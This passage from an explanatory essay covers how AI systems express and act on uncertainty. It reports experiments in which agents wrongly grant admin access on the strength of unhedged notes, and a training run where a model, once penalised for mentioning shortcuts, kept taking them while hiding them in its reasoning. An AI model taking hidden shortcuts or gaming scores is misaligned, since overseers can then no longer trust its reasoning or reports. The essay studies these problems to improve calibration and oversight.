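| Kept as plain fact | 11% | 28% |
| Dropped | 45% | 52% |

Among the claims that survived, about 20% lost their doubt when it was labelled, compared with 57% when it was in brackets. These limits were extreme, and Kwon found only a small effect when the model had more room. Both models come from the same company, so other companies' models may respond differently.

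This result is consistent with the failure of the extra fields in the sales office. A field preserves doubt only if it has a suitable value, such as "unverified", and the next program acts on that value. A field that records only the stage of a review can make an untested idea look official.

Labels worked least well when sources disagreed. One of Kwon's test claims was that a company's Helsinki office was responsible for a customer. The sales team had named Helsinki, but the account plan listed Berlin. The note had only one line for the source, so both had to fit into a single phrase, and the disagreement became easy to lose again. Kwon suggests leaving room for more than one source but has not tested this.

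## How models act on the hedges they receive

Even if every summary and form preserves a hedge, the hedge still has to change what the receiving program does. Suppose Alice used to be an administrator of a company's files but now has a job that only lets her view them. She asks to delete a folder, and the automated agent handling the request has only an old note to go on. If the note reads "Alice is probably an admin", the agent should pass the request to a person.

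### The same false claim in different words

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) gave five models this kind of decision. Access had four levels (viewer, editor, admin and owner), and the models could grant, deny or escalate a request. Alice was a viewer, but the note always described her as an admin, and only the note's wording changed. The table shows the share of all requests that each model wrongly granted.

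| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat claim | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat claim, credited to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat claim, credited to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
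| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The maximum was 81% because of the mix of requests. Models that reached this maximum granted Alice everything an admin may do and refused only what requires an owner, exactly as if the note were true. Naming a source made almost no difference, except that Haiku granted fewer requests when the claim came from a user.

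"Probably" stopped the two Claude models from making any wrong approvals and at least halved the number for the other three. "May" and "might" seem to work even better. GPT-4o mini wrongly granted an average of 13% of requests across the three words but 40% with "probably", so it must have wrongly granted almost none with the other two. This makes sense because "might" expresses more doubt than "probably".

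"Reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models. Kwon tested nine phrases that mark a claim as hearsay on three models and found no consistent pattern. "Sources say" worked like a claim with no hedge on all three, while "I heard" prevented all of Sonnet's wrong approvals but none of Llama's.

The models' written reasons suggest that some models overlook the hedge, while others notice it and approve the request anyway. GPT-4o mini and Llama never commented on "reportedly" when they approved a request. Sonnet did so in 18 of 19 approvals, pointing out that the claim came from memory and not from a verified source. A better-placed hedge might help with the first failure but not the second. However, Kwon identified these comments by keyword, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

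A stronger model, GPT-5.4, wrongly granted only 5% of requests when the note contained hearsay, and none when it contained "probably", "may" or "might". The smaller GPT-5.4 mini also wrongly granted few or no requests when the note contained one of those three words, but 41% when it contained hearsay.

When Alice really was an admin but a note stated without hedging that she was a viewer, all three models that Kwon tested denied her legitimate requests every time, so they were not simply biased toward approval. When the note was hedged, Sonnet and Llama escalated instead, but GPT-4o mini still denied every request.

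Hedges had less effect in a second task, in which the agent approved expenses and the note overstated the remaining budget. When the note stated the figure without a hedge, every model wrongly approved 38% of expenses, again the maximum. Adding "probably around" still left the rate between 30% and 38% for every model except Haiku. Only a statement that nobody had reconciled the figure brought the rate to 5% or below for all five models. This may be because an approximate budget can still look large enough to cover a small expense, whereas a person either is an admin or isn't.

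### Notes that outlast the facts

Alice's old note would normally come from memory software, which turns conversations into short notes that an agent can read in later sessions. Kwon tested two such products, mem0 and LangMem, on conversations in which someone mentioned Alice's promotion to admin and then moved on to other subjects. The promotion was real, but the company later reversed it.

When the reversal came up in the same conversation, both products recorded it, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the reversal happened elsewhere, both kept the promotion as a plain fact. The agent, which ran on Sonnet, then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. The note from mem0 included an approximate date for the promotion, so the agent could have noticed its age. In LangMem's note, the date was only "last week", which was out of date a week later.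 Nobody had lied or made a mistake here, but Kwon found that a deliberately planted false claim has the same effect.

Kwon tested whether rewriting was the cause by comparing the two products with software that stores each message word for word. Both products turned a casual remark about a promotion into a plain fact in all ten trials, and the word-for-word store never did. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because Kwon counted a note as a plain fact if it no longer showed who had made the claim, and a store that copies each message together with its speaker can't fail that test. The remark, though casual, also contained no hedge such as "probably".

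Storing the exact words also did little by itself to change decisions. Four of the five models still wrongly granted 72% of requests, the maximum in this test, and only Sonnet granted fewer. This fits the results in the table above, because the stored message was an unhedged claim with a named source.

Other tests used real hedges and found that rewriting removes many but not all of them. Zep, a memory product that stores facts as a network, never restated a "probably" claim as fact in 12 attempts, but it did so with "rumor has it" claims in 11 of 12. *FACTWASH* (2026), another of Kwon's studies, ran mem0 on ten pieces of hedged hearsay. Mem0 produced eight notes, and an automatic check flagged five for losing the doubt. One rumour that Alice had admin access became a statement that her promotion took place "around late July or early August 2026", a date that was not in the original. In a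 larger collection, Kwon found that 55% of notes from conversational hearsay lost the signs of how reliable the claim was, compared with 7% of notes from business email.

Memory software can also lose a warning that a fact may be temporary, even when the warning is not a hedge. "I am working at Corvida" expresses no doubt, but it suggests more strongly than "I work at Corvida" that the job may be temporary. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) gave three models 381 matched pairs of such statements to turn into notes. In 210 pairs, the model changed "is working" to "works" or made a similar change, and it never made only the opposite change. The same loss occurred in mem0 and two other memory products.

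Panthi and colleagues then gave models one of the two versions of a note, along with a request that they could complete immediately or check with the user first. GLM-5.2 acted without asking on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes. The difference was smaller for Gemini 3 Flash (46% and 39%), while Kimi K2.6 acted without asking less often on "works" notes (58%) than on "is working" notes (66%). GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 checked every note that was at least a month old, and Gemma 4 31B checked none.

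When the notes also contained the user's own words, GLM-5.2 distinguished between the two versions again. In 113 pairs it acted on the "works" version but not the "is working" version, and in 18 it did the reverse. With ordinary rewritten notes, the counts were 23 and 19. The study measured how often models asked, not how often acting without asking led to a mistake.

In one of these experiments, even an explicit end date had little effect, and models used at least 59 of 60 facts whose stated end month had already passed. Another experiment showed models the note's date and today's date and let them answer "unknown". They gave that answer for nearly all expired facts. The two experiments differed in several ways, so the "unknown" option may not fully explain the different results.

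### Labels, instructions and a second source

An obvious remedy is to label a doubtful note "unverified". Kwon tested this label on false notes, where it should prevent wrong approvals, and on true notes, where the agent should simply decide.

| Model | Wrong approvals, flat false note | Wrong approvals, labelled false note | Needless escalations, labelled true note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
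| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The label did not reduce wrong approvals by GPT-4o mini or Qwen. It helped the Claude models, but they then escalated many requests they could have settled. Its effect was also unstable. When Kwon added a label to notes written by mem0, wrong approvals fell from 72% to 32% for GPT-4o mini but only to 52% for Sonnet, which reverses their order in the table.

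Kwon suggests that a label leaves the unhedged claim beside it unchanged, while "probably" changes the claim itself. That may be part of the reason, but "recorded but never verified" is much like a label, and it stopped nearly all wrong approvals in the first experiment. The exact wording seems to matter in ways this explanation doesn't predict. A labelled field can therefore survive compression, as in Kwon's experiment with bracketed doubt, and still have no effect on the program that reads it.

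Kwon next told the agent that the note was unreliable and that it should escalate any request that depended on it. All five models stopped making wrong approvals, but they also escalated every request when the note was true. They were following the instruction, since the note was their only information about Alice and every decision depended on it. The company would have avoided the errors by having a person make all the decisions.

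A second source worked much better. Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory that listed Alice's real access level. They denied the requests that a viewer may not make and granted legitimate ones, with no errors or escalations, even when the false note contained no hedge. However, Kwon told the models that the directory was authoritative and made sure it was correct. An agent with such a directory doesn't need the note. The experiment shows that models will follow a reliable source over an unreliable note, but not that they can tell which of two doubtful sources to believe.

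Kwon also tried telling the model that writes the notes to keep any hedge it finds. On hedged hearsay, wrong approvals fell from 45% to 10% and escalations rose from 35% to 70%, so the agent escalated the requests it would otherwise have wrongly approved. Notes based on confident statements stayed confident, and the agent acted on them without errors or escalations.

Kwon worked alone and constructed all these scenarios, so the percentages don't show how often real agents make such mistakes. Most of the models are also well behind current ones. The contrast between flat and hedged claims is more reliable than any single figure, because it appeared in both tasks and persisted when Kwon made the models' output more random.

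### Models that grade answers

Developers often use a language model as a judge to mark another model's answers or choose the better of two. A judge that marks answers right or wrong should ignore hedges, since "I'm not sure, but it's Paris" is right if the answer is Paris.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this on five models that are now old. It took answers that people had already marked, added hedges without changing the content, and gave each judge the question and a reference answer. The table shows the results for 1,000 GPT-4 answers.

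| Judge | Right answers accepted, plain | Right answers accepted, hedged | Wrong answers accepted, plain | Wrong answers accepted, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Four of the five judges accepted both right and wrong answers less often when the answers were hedged. GPT-4o rejected about a fifth of the right answers that it had accepted without a hedge. The gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers narrowed from 74.8 to 62.3 percentage points, so the hedges made it worse at telling them apart, not just stricter. Some of the added phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", resemble an abstention, which may explain part of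 the effect.

Hedging can also lead a model acting as a judge to prefer the weaker of two models. With plain answers, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers only, the figure fell to 22.8%.

The bias may depend on how a developer prompts the judge. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer sound more assertive raised the probability that the judge would choose it by at most two percentage points with one prompting method and by 8 to 14 points with another. Models also favour confident answers when they judge people. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models scoring job interviews gave confident answers an average of 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61. A candidate who says "I think" out of habit could lose marks for it.

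### How scoring trains hedges away

Biased grading has a lasting effect when developers use the grades in training. Many developers train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. If the reward model penalises hedges, the language model learns to avoid them.

Suppose a reward model uses one of the following sets of scores.

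| Answer | Useful scores | Biased scores |
|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | 4 | 4 |
| Right, hedged | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong, hedged | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 1 |

If the language model has a probability *p* of being right, a plain answer averages 4*p* under the useful scores, and a hedged one averages 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Hedging therefore scores higher when *p* is below 0.5. Under the biased scores, a plain answer averages 1 + 3*p* and a hedged one averages 3*p* − 1. The plain answer is better by two points whatever the value of *p*, so the language model learns to state even its least likely guesses as facts.

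Results for real reward models resemble the biased column. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. All five preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

Earlier work found the same bias. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Models trained on human preferences used more expressions of certainty than hedges, while models without that training did the opposite. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models also preferred answers with higher confidence scores, even when people had rejected those answers.

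Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, *h*, before it calculates a score. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged and plain answers and took the difference between the averages as the direction, *d*, that represents hedging. After scaling *d* to length one, they removed that direction from every answer:

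corrected *h* = *h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*

After the correction, the reward models still preferred plain answers where they had ranked the answers correctly, but preferred hedged ones where they had ranked them incorrectly. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. This pattern of preferences is close to the useful column, but Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected scores, so they did not test whether its hedges would become more informative.

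### Doubt in the question

Models can also meet uncertainty in the task itself, as when a doctor enters a case with some details missing. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) added warnings of increasing strength to 500 multiple-choice medical questions. In the strongest, they told the models that the information might be insufficient and asked for a cautious answer. GPT-5's average confidence fell only from 80.9% to 79.8%. GPT-4o mini's fell the most of the five models, from 90.1% to 86.0%.

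The warnings did not remove any information from the questions, and accuracy under them stayed about the same, at 82.8% and 83.6% for GPT-5, although the study's abstract describes it as falling. Models were therefore right to ignore these warnings, though the researchers treat this as a failure to respond to uncertainty. Overconfidence was a separate problem. Mistral 7B, for example, stated about 98% confidence and was right half the time, with or without a warning.

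In a harder test, the researchers replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. GPT-5's average stated confidence fell to 69%, but it still usually chose a wrong answer. The test is somewhat unfair, because the question still contained enough information to determine the answer. A model that knew the missing answer might reasonably have chosen the closest alternative.

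Putting a probability into words can also change a model's choices. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) first measured the percentage that each of seven models treated as equivalent to each of 14 phrases. For example, a model chose between a 70% chance of a prize and a "likely" chance of the same prize. Its value for "likely" was the percentage at which it chose each option half the time.

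The researchers then took 35 pairs of lotteries, replaced the numbers with the closest matching phrases and had each model choose 256 times per pair. The choices should have stayed the same if the models treated the phrases as equivalent to the numbers. For most models, the general willingness to take risks changed little, but the weight they gave to losses and their treatment of probabilities changed more. Larger models changed less than smaller ones.

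Some of the shift may come from imperfect matches between phrases and numbers. Wang and colleagues also summarised the choices using prospect theory, which describes how people choose between gambles, but it fitted two of the seven models' choices poorly even without the phrases. The study is therefore better evidence that wording affects the choices than that it affects them in a particular direction.

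### Which mistakes people also make

Like people, the seven models that Wang and colleagues tested agreed on the approximate order of the phrases but not on the probability each one expresses. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

How closely a model's reading of hedges appears to match people's depends on which human figures it is compared with. Wang and colleagues used figures that put "possible" at 60% and "likely" at 80%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) draws on older studies that put "likely" at 70% to 72%, and their average for "possible" is 18 points lower than the one Wang and colleagues used. A model that reads "possible" as 50% would be too cautious by the first standard and too confident by the second. Even so, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists "possible" among five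 phrases on which human studies agree well enough for a standard scale, along with "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

People's expectations also affect how they read a hedge. They give the same phrase a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. Models make a similar adjustment for statements they already rate as true, but Belem and colleagues found that the adjustment was much larger in models than in people.

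People can ignore hedges when they check an answer against a reference, but hedges can count against an answer when people choose which one they prefer. In the experiment on automated judges, human graders marked 100 answers and were right 87.3% of the time with plain answers and 87.0% with hedged ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined preference data in which people tended to reject answers with hedges. Reward models learn from such preferences, so they may have picked up this bias from people. Most of the automated judges in the experiment penalised hedges even when they had the reference answer.

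The size of the reaction differs too. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges lowered people's agreement with the AI by about six points. In Kwon's first experiment, a hedge often either stopped every wrong approval or had no effect. The tasks were very different, and Kwon's agents could escalate, while Kim and colleagues' participants had to answer. An all-or-nothing response still matters when a company uses one model for thousands of decisions. If ten employees read "Alice is reportedly an admin", one may well ask who reported it. Ten copies of the same model are likely to make the same decision, so if one misses the problem, the others probably will too.

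## Designing hedges that are honest and change behaviour

A hedge can't help people or programs, however carefully they read it, if the model had no incentive to put it in the right place. Designing good hedges therefore starts with the incentives that models and the companies that train them have to admit doubt.

### Why a hedge is cheap talk

An honest signal benefits its sender only when it is true. A money-back guarantee comes close, because a seller who offers one on a faulty product has to pay refunds. But a model can write "I'm not sure" just as easily when the answer isn't doubtful, and the reader usually can't see how uncertain the model was. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that take no effort to send and can't be checked.

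Cheap talk can still be true and useful. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that it can convey information when the speaker and listener want similar outcomes, but conveys less as their interests diverge. Readers want hedges on the answers most likely to be wrong, but liability, user satisfaction and grading give developers reasons to want something else.

A company that fears lawsuits benefits from hedging every answer. A hedge does it little harm when the answer is right and may help its defence when the answer is wrong, so its hedges become disclaimers attached to every answer.

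Hedges that are honest and change behaviour often satisfy users less. People were less willing to use Kim and colleagues' medical search engine when its answers included "I'm not sure", and the Codenames players preferred moderate doubt. A company that trains its model to please users could therefore end up with one that rarely hedges or one that often hedges mildly.

### Scoring that makes honesty pay

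Grading distorts hedges most directly, because developers train and select models by their scores. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare two models that differ only in whether they guess when unsure. Suppose both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that guesses scores 64 on average, with 36 wrong answers, and looks better than the model that says when it doesn't know, which scores 60. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used tests that give no credit for expressing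 uncertainty, including GPQA (hard science questions) and SWE-bench (programming).

This kind of grading also favours false precision. If the question is someone's birthday, "30 September" might earn a point, but "sometime in autumn" can't, even if true. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

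A hedged guess such as "I'm not sure, but 30 September" earns the same point as the plain date if the grader checks only the date. Right-or-wrong grading therefore penalizes abstaining but not hedging, unless the grader is biased against hedges, as most of the automated judges tested in 2024 were.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests instead of adding more specialised ones. One option is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and an abstention scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure. This scoring rewards abstention below that threshold, but it doesn't reward a model for sounding less certain when it is 80% sure than when it is 99% sure.

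The Brier score provides that reason. The model states a probability that its answer is right, and its loss is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the real chance of being right is *p* and the model states *q*, then:

expected loss = *p* × (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) × *q*²

For a model that is 60% sure, and right to be, the losses are:

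| Stated confidence | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

The truthful answer has the lowest loss, which makes this a proper scoring rule. The formula simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², so the extra loss grows with the square of the gap between stated confidence *q* and actual confidence *p*. Overstating confidence by 40 points adds 0.16, and understating it by 10 points adds 0.01.

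If developers use the Brier score alone, a model could give an answer that it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and lose nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by giving one point for a right answer and then subtracting the Brier loss. A model that states its true confidence, *p*, then scores *p*² on average, which is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and zero for a deliberately wrong one. Not every proper scoring rule works in this combination. With the logarithmic score, whose penalty for confident mistakes has no limit, the answer with a 60% chance would score about −0.07 on average, which is worse than the zero for a deliberately wrong one.

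Damani and colleagues used this reward to train a small Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. They compared it with the same model trained only to answer correctly.

| Measure | Trained to be right | Trained with the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error (points) | 37 | 3 |
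| Discrimination | 50% | 69% |
| Accuracy, six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other sets (points) | 46 | 21 |
| Discrimination, six other sets | 50% | 68% |

After the ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier term made it informative with almost no loss of accuracy, but on unfamiliar questions the stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. The method also requires questions with known answers, so it can't directly score advice on whether to change jobs.

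The model in this experiment stated numbers, and turning a good number into a good hedge takes another step. Liu and colleagues' MetaFaith study found that existing methods for matching confidence to accuracy did little to make a model's wording more faithful, and could make it less so.

### How a penalty can hide a problem

Developers might try the simpler approach of penalising whatever they don't want to read. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that shows the danger. The run penalised shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good score without doing the task as intended, but the penalty accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model wrote before answering.

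Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs reflect the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

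In a similar run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. It was a small run and not part of any released model. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

The finding is about cheating, but a penalty on hedges could similarly train a model to stop stating its doubt while remaining just as unsure. The Brier score avoids this problem if an answer without a hedge counts as 100% confidence, because an unsure model then scores worse on average when it leaves out its doubt than when it states it.

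### What a useful hedge needs

Better scoring can make hedges more truthful, but readers also have to be able to use them. A good hedge should probably be informative, apply to one claim, give a reason and name a check the reader can make. It should probably also be rare enough to notice and stay with the claim when the output is passed to another person or program. Some of these requirements have better evidence than others.

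Informative hedges have the strongest case. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, they helped people tell good moves from bad ones, while hedges based on the model's own uncertainty did not. The main counterevidence is that random hedges improved accuracy in the medical experiment, but the AI in that experiment was wrong half the time.

Informative hedges also have to become rarer as models improve. Suppose, as before, that an answer is worth checking only if its risk of error is above 30%, and that the model is wrong on 9% of its answers. At most 30 of every 100 answers can be worth checking, even if the hedges catch every error, because nine errors among more than 30 answers is an error rate below 30%. If the model is wrong on 3% of its answers, the limit is 10.

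Rarity itself may make people notice a hedge, but this is less certain because researchers have hardly tested how people get used to doubt in AI answers. Rare hedges could also make unhedged errors look more reliable.

The need for a hedge to survive a handoff can conflict with the other requirements. A reason and a suggested check make a hedge longer, and a program that shortens the text may cut them. Putting the doubt in a separate label helps preserve it, but some models ignore the label. Putting the basic doubt in the claim itself ("probably closes at 5 p.m.") and the details in a separate field is therefore safer.

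### U-Lens

In July 2026, Mei and colleagues described U-Lens, an interface for reading long AI answers. It is the best test of hedges that apply to one claim, give a reason for doubt and name a check. In the team's earlier interviews, users had responded differently to different doubts. They preferred to search the web for a suspicious date or name, but to ask the model again about a vague explanation. They ignored some doubts because the point didn't matter.

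U-Lens first divides an answer into possible problems, which may be a word, a sentence, a passage or a conflict between two statements. For most of these, a statistical model estimates the chance that the text is factually supported, using signals such as the probabilities the language model assigned to its words. Mei and colleagues trained this estimator on 7,059 pieces of text that GPT-5.4 had labelled with the help of web searches. The priority of a problem is:

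priority = 1 − estimated chance that the text is supported

The system prioritises conflicts between statements by another model's confidence that each conflict exists. The reader sees the problems highlighted in the text and ranked in a panel beside it. Clicking a problem opens a card that explains what may be wrong, what evidence would settle it and which check to try, with an estimate of the effort. Readers can hide low-priority problems or ask for less detail.

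Eighteen regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26, tried U-Lens and a simpler interface that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both interfaces used the same estimator, so the comparison mainly tested ways of presenting doubt. Each participant reviewed one text with each interface, as if preparing it for a teammate. They could make five checks per text, such as opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model, and then wrote a note on what they had checked and what was still doubtful.

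| Measure | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on accurate claims (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. U-Lens clearly helped people choose what to check, but it is less clear that it helped them judge it correctly. The averages for checks and judgements are possible with 16 participants but not 18, so two people's records may be missing. If there were 16, only two of the 80 checks made with U-Lens were of accurate claims, but participants judged correctly in only 58. In at least 20 checks, therefore, the claim contained an error that the participant failed to identify.

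The interviews suggest that specific doubts were useful because they showed participants what was in question. One participant objected to a plain label: "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" Seventeen of the 18 participants said the cards helped them see what was at issue, and ten said the system helped them decide what to ask or look for. Participants chose the system's main suggested check in 43 of 90 cases, so they weren't following it blindly.

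The same interviews contain the best evidence against so much detail. Eight participants found the explanations too long or repetitive. Six worried that jumping between marked passages broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One said that if an error were in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Mei and colleagues measured the quality of the checks and notes, not the number of errors left in the final text, so we can't tell from their study how often this happened.

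The study also can't show which part of U-Lens mattered most, because participants got the ranking, the reasons and the suggested checks together. The texts came from a small model and contained enough errors for each of five checks to find one. If a text had one error in a hundred claims and the tool flagged a dozen of them, most of the flagged claims would be accurate.

### A clinical rubric for doubt

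If specific hedges are better than vague ones, graders should reward them. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, suggest how to do this for medical answers. They published the rubric in September and revised it in October. One of its scales covers the expression of uncertainty:

| Score | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sounds certain about a case that is really ambiguous |
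| 2 | Hedges generically, as in "please consult a doctor" |
| 3 | Names the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray |
| 4 | Matches its confidence to the evidence and separates what is established from what is uncertain or missing |
| 5 | Also explains the doubt and, where relevant, gives a next step or says why nothing can resolve it yet |

On this scale, an answer scores only a 2 if its only sign of doubt is the usual advice to see a doctor. A model that can ask questions should also ask for missing information instead of hedging. On a separate scale for seeking information, an answer that fails to request something essential can't normally score above 2.

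The rubric treats emergencies differently. To get the top score for recognising an emergency, an answer must make the urgency unmistakable and avoid hedging that could affect care. It can still express doubt about the diagnosis, as in "This may be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now", which hedges only the cause.

Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether different graders would agree or whether higher-scoring answers lead to better care. The ranking reflects their judgement, informed by earlier work on medical education and AI. The rubric also can't measure calibration, because it scores one case at a time. A model could learn to attach a plausible reason to every answer and score 3 each time without getting any better at identifying its own errors.

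### Numbers, abstention, pauses and referrals

Numbers are the closest alternative to hedges in words. A reader who sees "70%" doesn't have to guess what "likely" means, and a pharmacist and somebody settling a bet can each apply their own threshold. But numbers can look more exact than they are, and a single score for a long answer doesn't show which claim is doubtful. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, such a score did not make people more accurate. Words can describe the specific problem, and they fit easily into a conversation. Words and numbers work well together. David Budescu and colleagues found that readers of climate reports came closer to the official meaning of a phrase when its numerical range was printed beside it.

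Abstention is safest when a wrong answer would be very harmful and the reader has no way to check it. But when a model abstains, it sets one threshold for everybody, whereas a hedge lets each reader decide whether an answer is likely enough to be right. If a model withholds every answer with less than an 80% chance of being right, somebody who only wants a starting point for a search loses many useful leads.

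Forced pauses make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had some of their 199 participants decide before seeing an AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than simply showing explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Unlike hedges, pauses don't depend on how well the model's uncertainty estimates predict its errors, but they take time on every answer. If an error counts as a loss of 10 units, as before, and a pause as a loss of half a unit, pauses have to prevent at least five errors per 100 answers to make up for the time they take. Pausing only on doubtful answers would take less time, but it would again depend on the model's uncertainty estimates.

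Rules that send low-confidence outputs to a person work even if the reader ignores hedges, but they work badly when the model's stated confidence is inaccurate. In an extreme case, the model that Damani and colleagues trained only to be right was right 63% of the time, and its scores imply that it stated close to 100% confidence almost every time. A rule that sent answers below 70% confidence to a person would have sent hardly any, although more than a third were wrong. If the threshold is too high, reviewers get a long queue of right answers and may start approving answers without looking. The reviewer also needs something the model lacks, such as a second source or the authority to order a test.

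### One hedge for four readers

Suppose an AI system helps a clinic renew prescriptions. A patient takes metformin, a diabetes drug that can build up in the body if the kidneys work poorly. Doctors usually review the dose if the patient's eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, falls below 45, and stop the drug if it falls below 30. This patient's last result was 52, but it is 14 months old. The system writes, "The current dose may need review."

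That sentence is true, but it gives no reason and no next step. Better versions depend on what each reader can do:

| Reader | Rewritten hedge |
|---|---|
| Patient | Your metformin dose suited your kidneys at your last test, but that was 14 months ago, so it may now be too high. Ask your clinic for a kidney blood test. Keep taking your usual dose unless they tell you to change it. |
| Physician | Metformin 1,000 mg twice daily is probably still suitable (eGFR 52), but that result is 14 months old. Repeat eGFR before renewing. |
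| Programmer | `renewal_ok` rejects kidney results more than 12 months old. I assumed this limit because the specification doesn't give one, and I haven't tested it. Run it with a result from 14 months ago, which should return `needs_test`. |

The patient can't order a test but can ask for one, and needs to know what to do in the meantime. The physician already knows why kidney function matters, so the hedge only needs to give the age of the result. The programmer's doubt is about the code, not the patient. A test of the code can settle part of it, but only someone at the clinic can confirm that 12 months is the right limit.

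A program needs the same information in a fixed form:

```json
{
  "claim": "Metformin 1,000 mg twice daily is probably still suitable",
  "chance_right": 0.80,
  "reason": "Last eGFR result is 14 months old",
  "needed_check": "New eGFR result"
}
```

It also needs a threshold, which is the earlier rule for when to check, restated in terms of confidence:

threshold = 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

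With the earlier costs of 3 units per check and 10 per error, the threshold is 70%, and the program would renew this prescription automatically. But a wrong dose could cause serious harm. If an error costs 100 units, the threshold is 97%, and the same 80% confidence sends the request to a clinician:

```python
if note.get("chance_right", 0) < 0.97:
    send_to_clinician(note)
else:
    renew_prescription(note)
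```

Ordinary code should apply this rule, because a language model that reads the note might ignore its confidence score. The code treats a missing score as zero, so a note that loses its score at a handoff goes to a person instead of being treated as certain. The claim still includes the word "probably" in case another program copies only that line.

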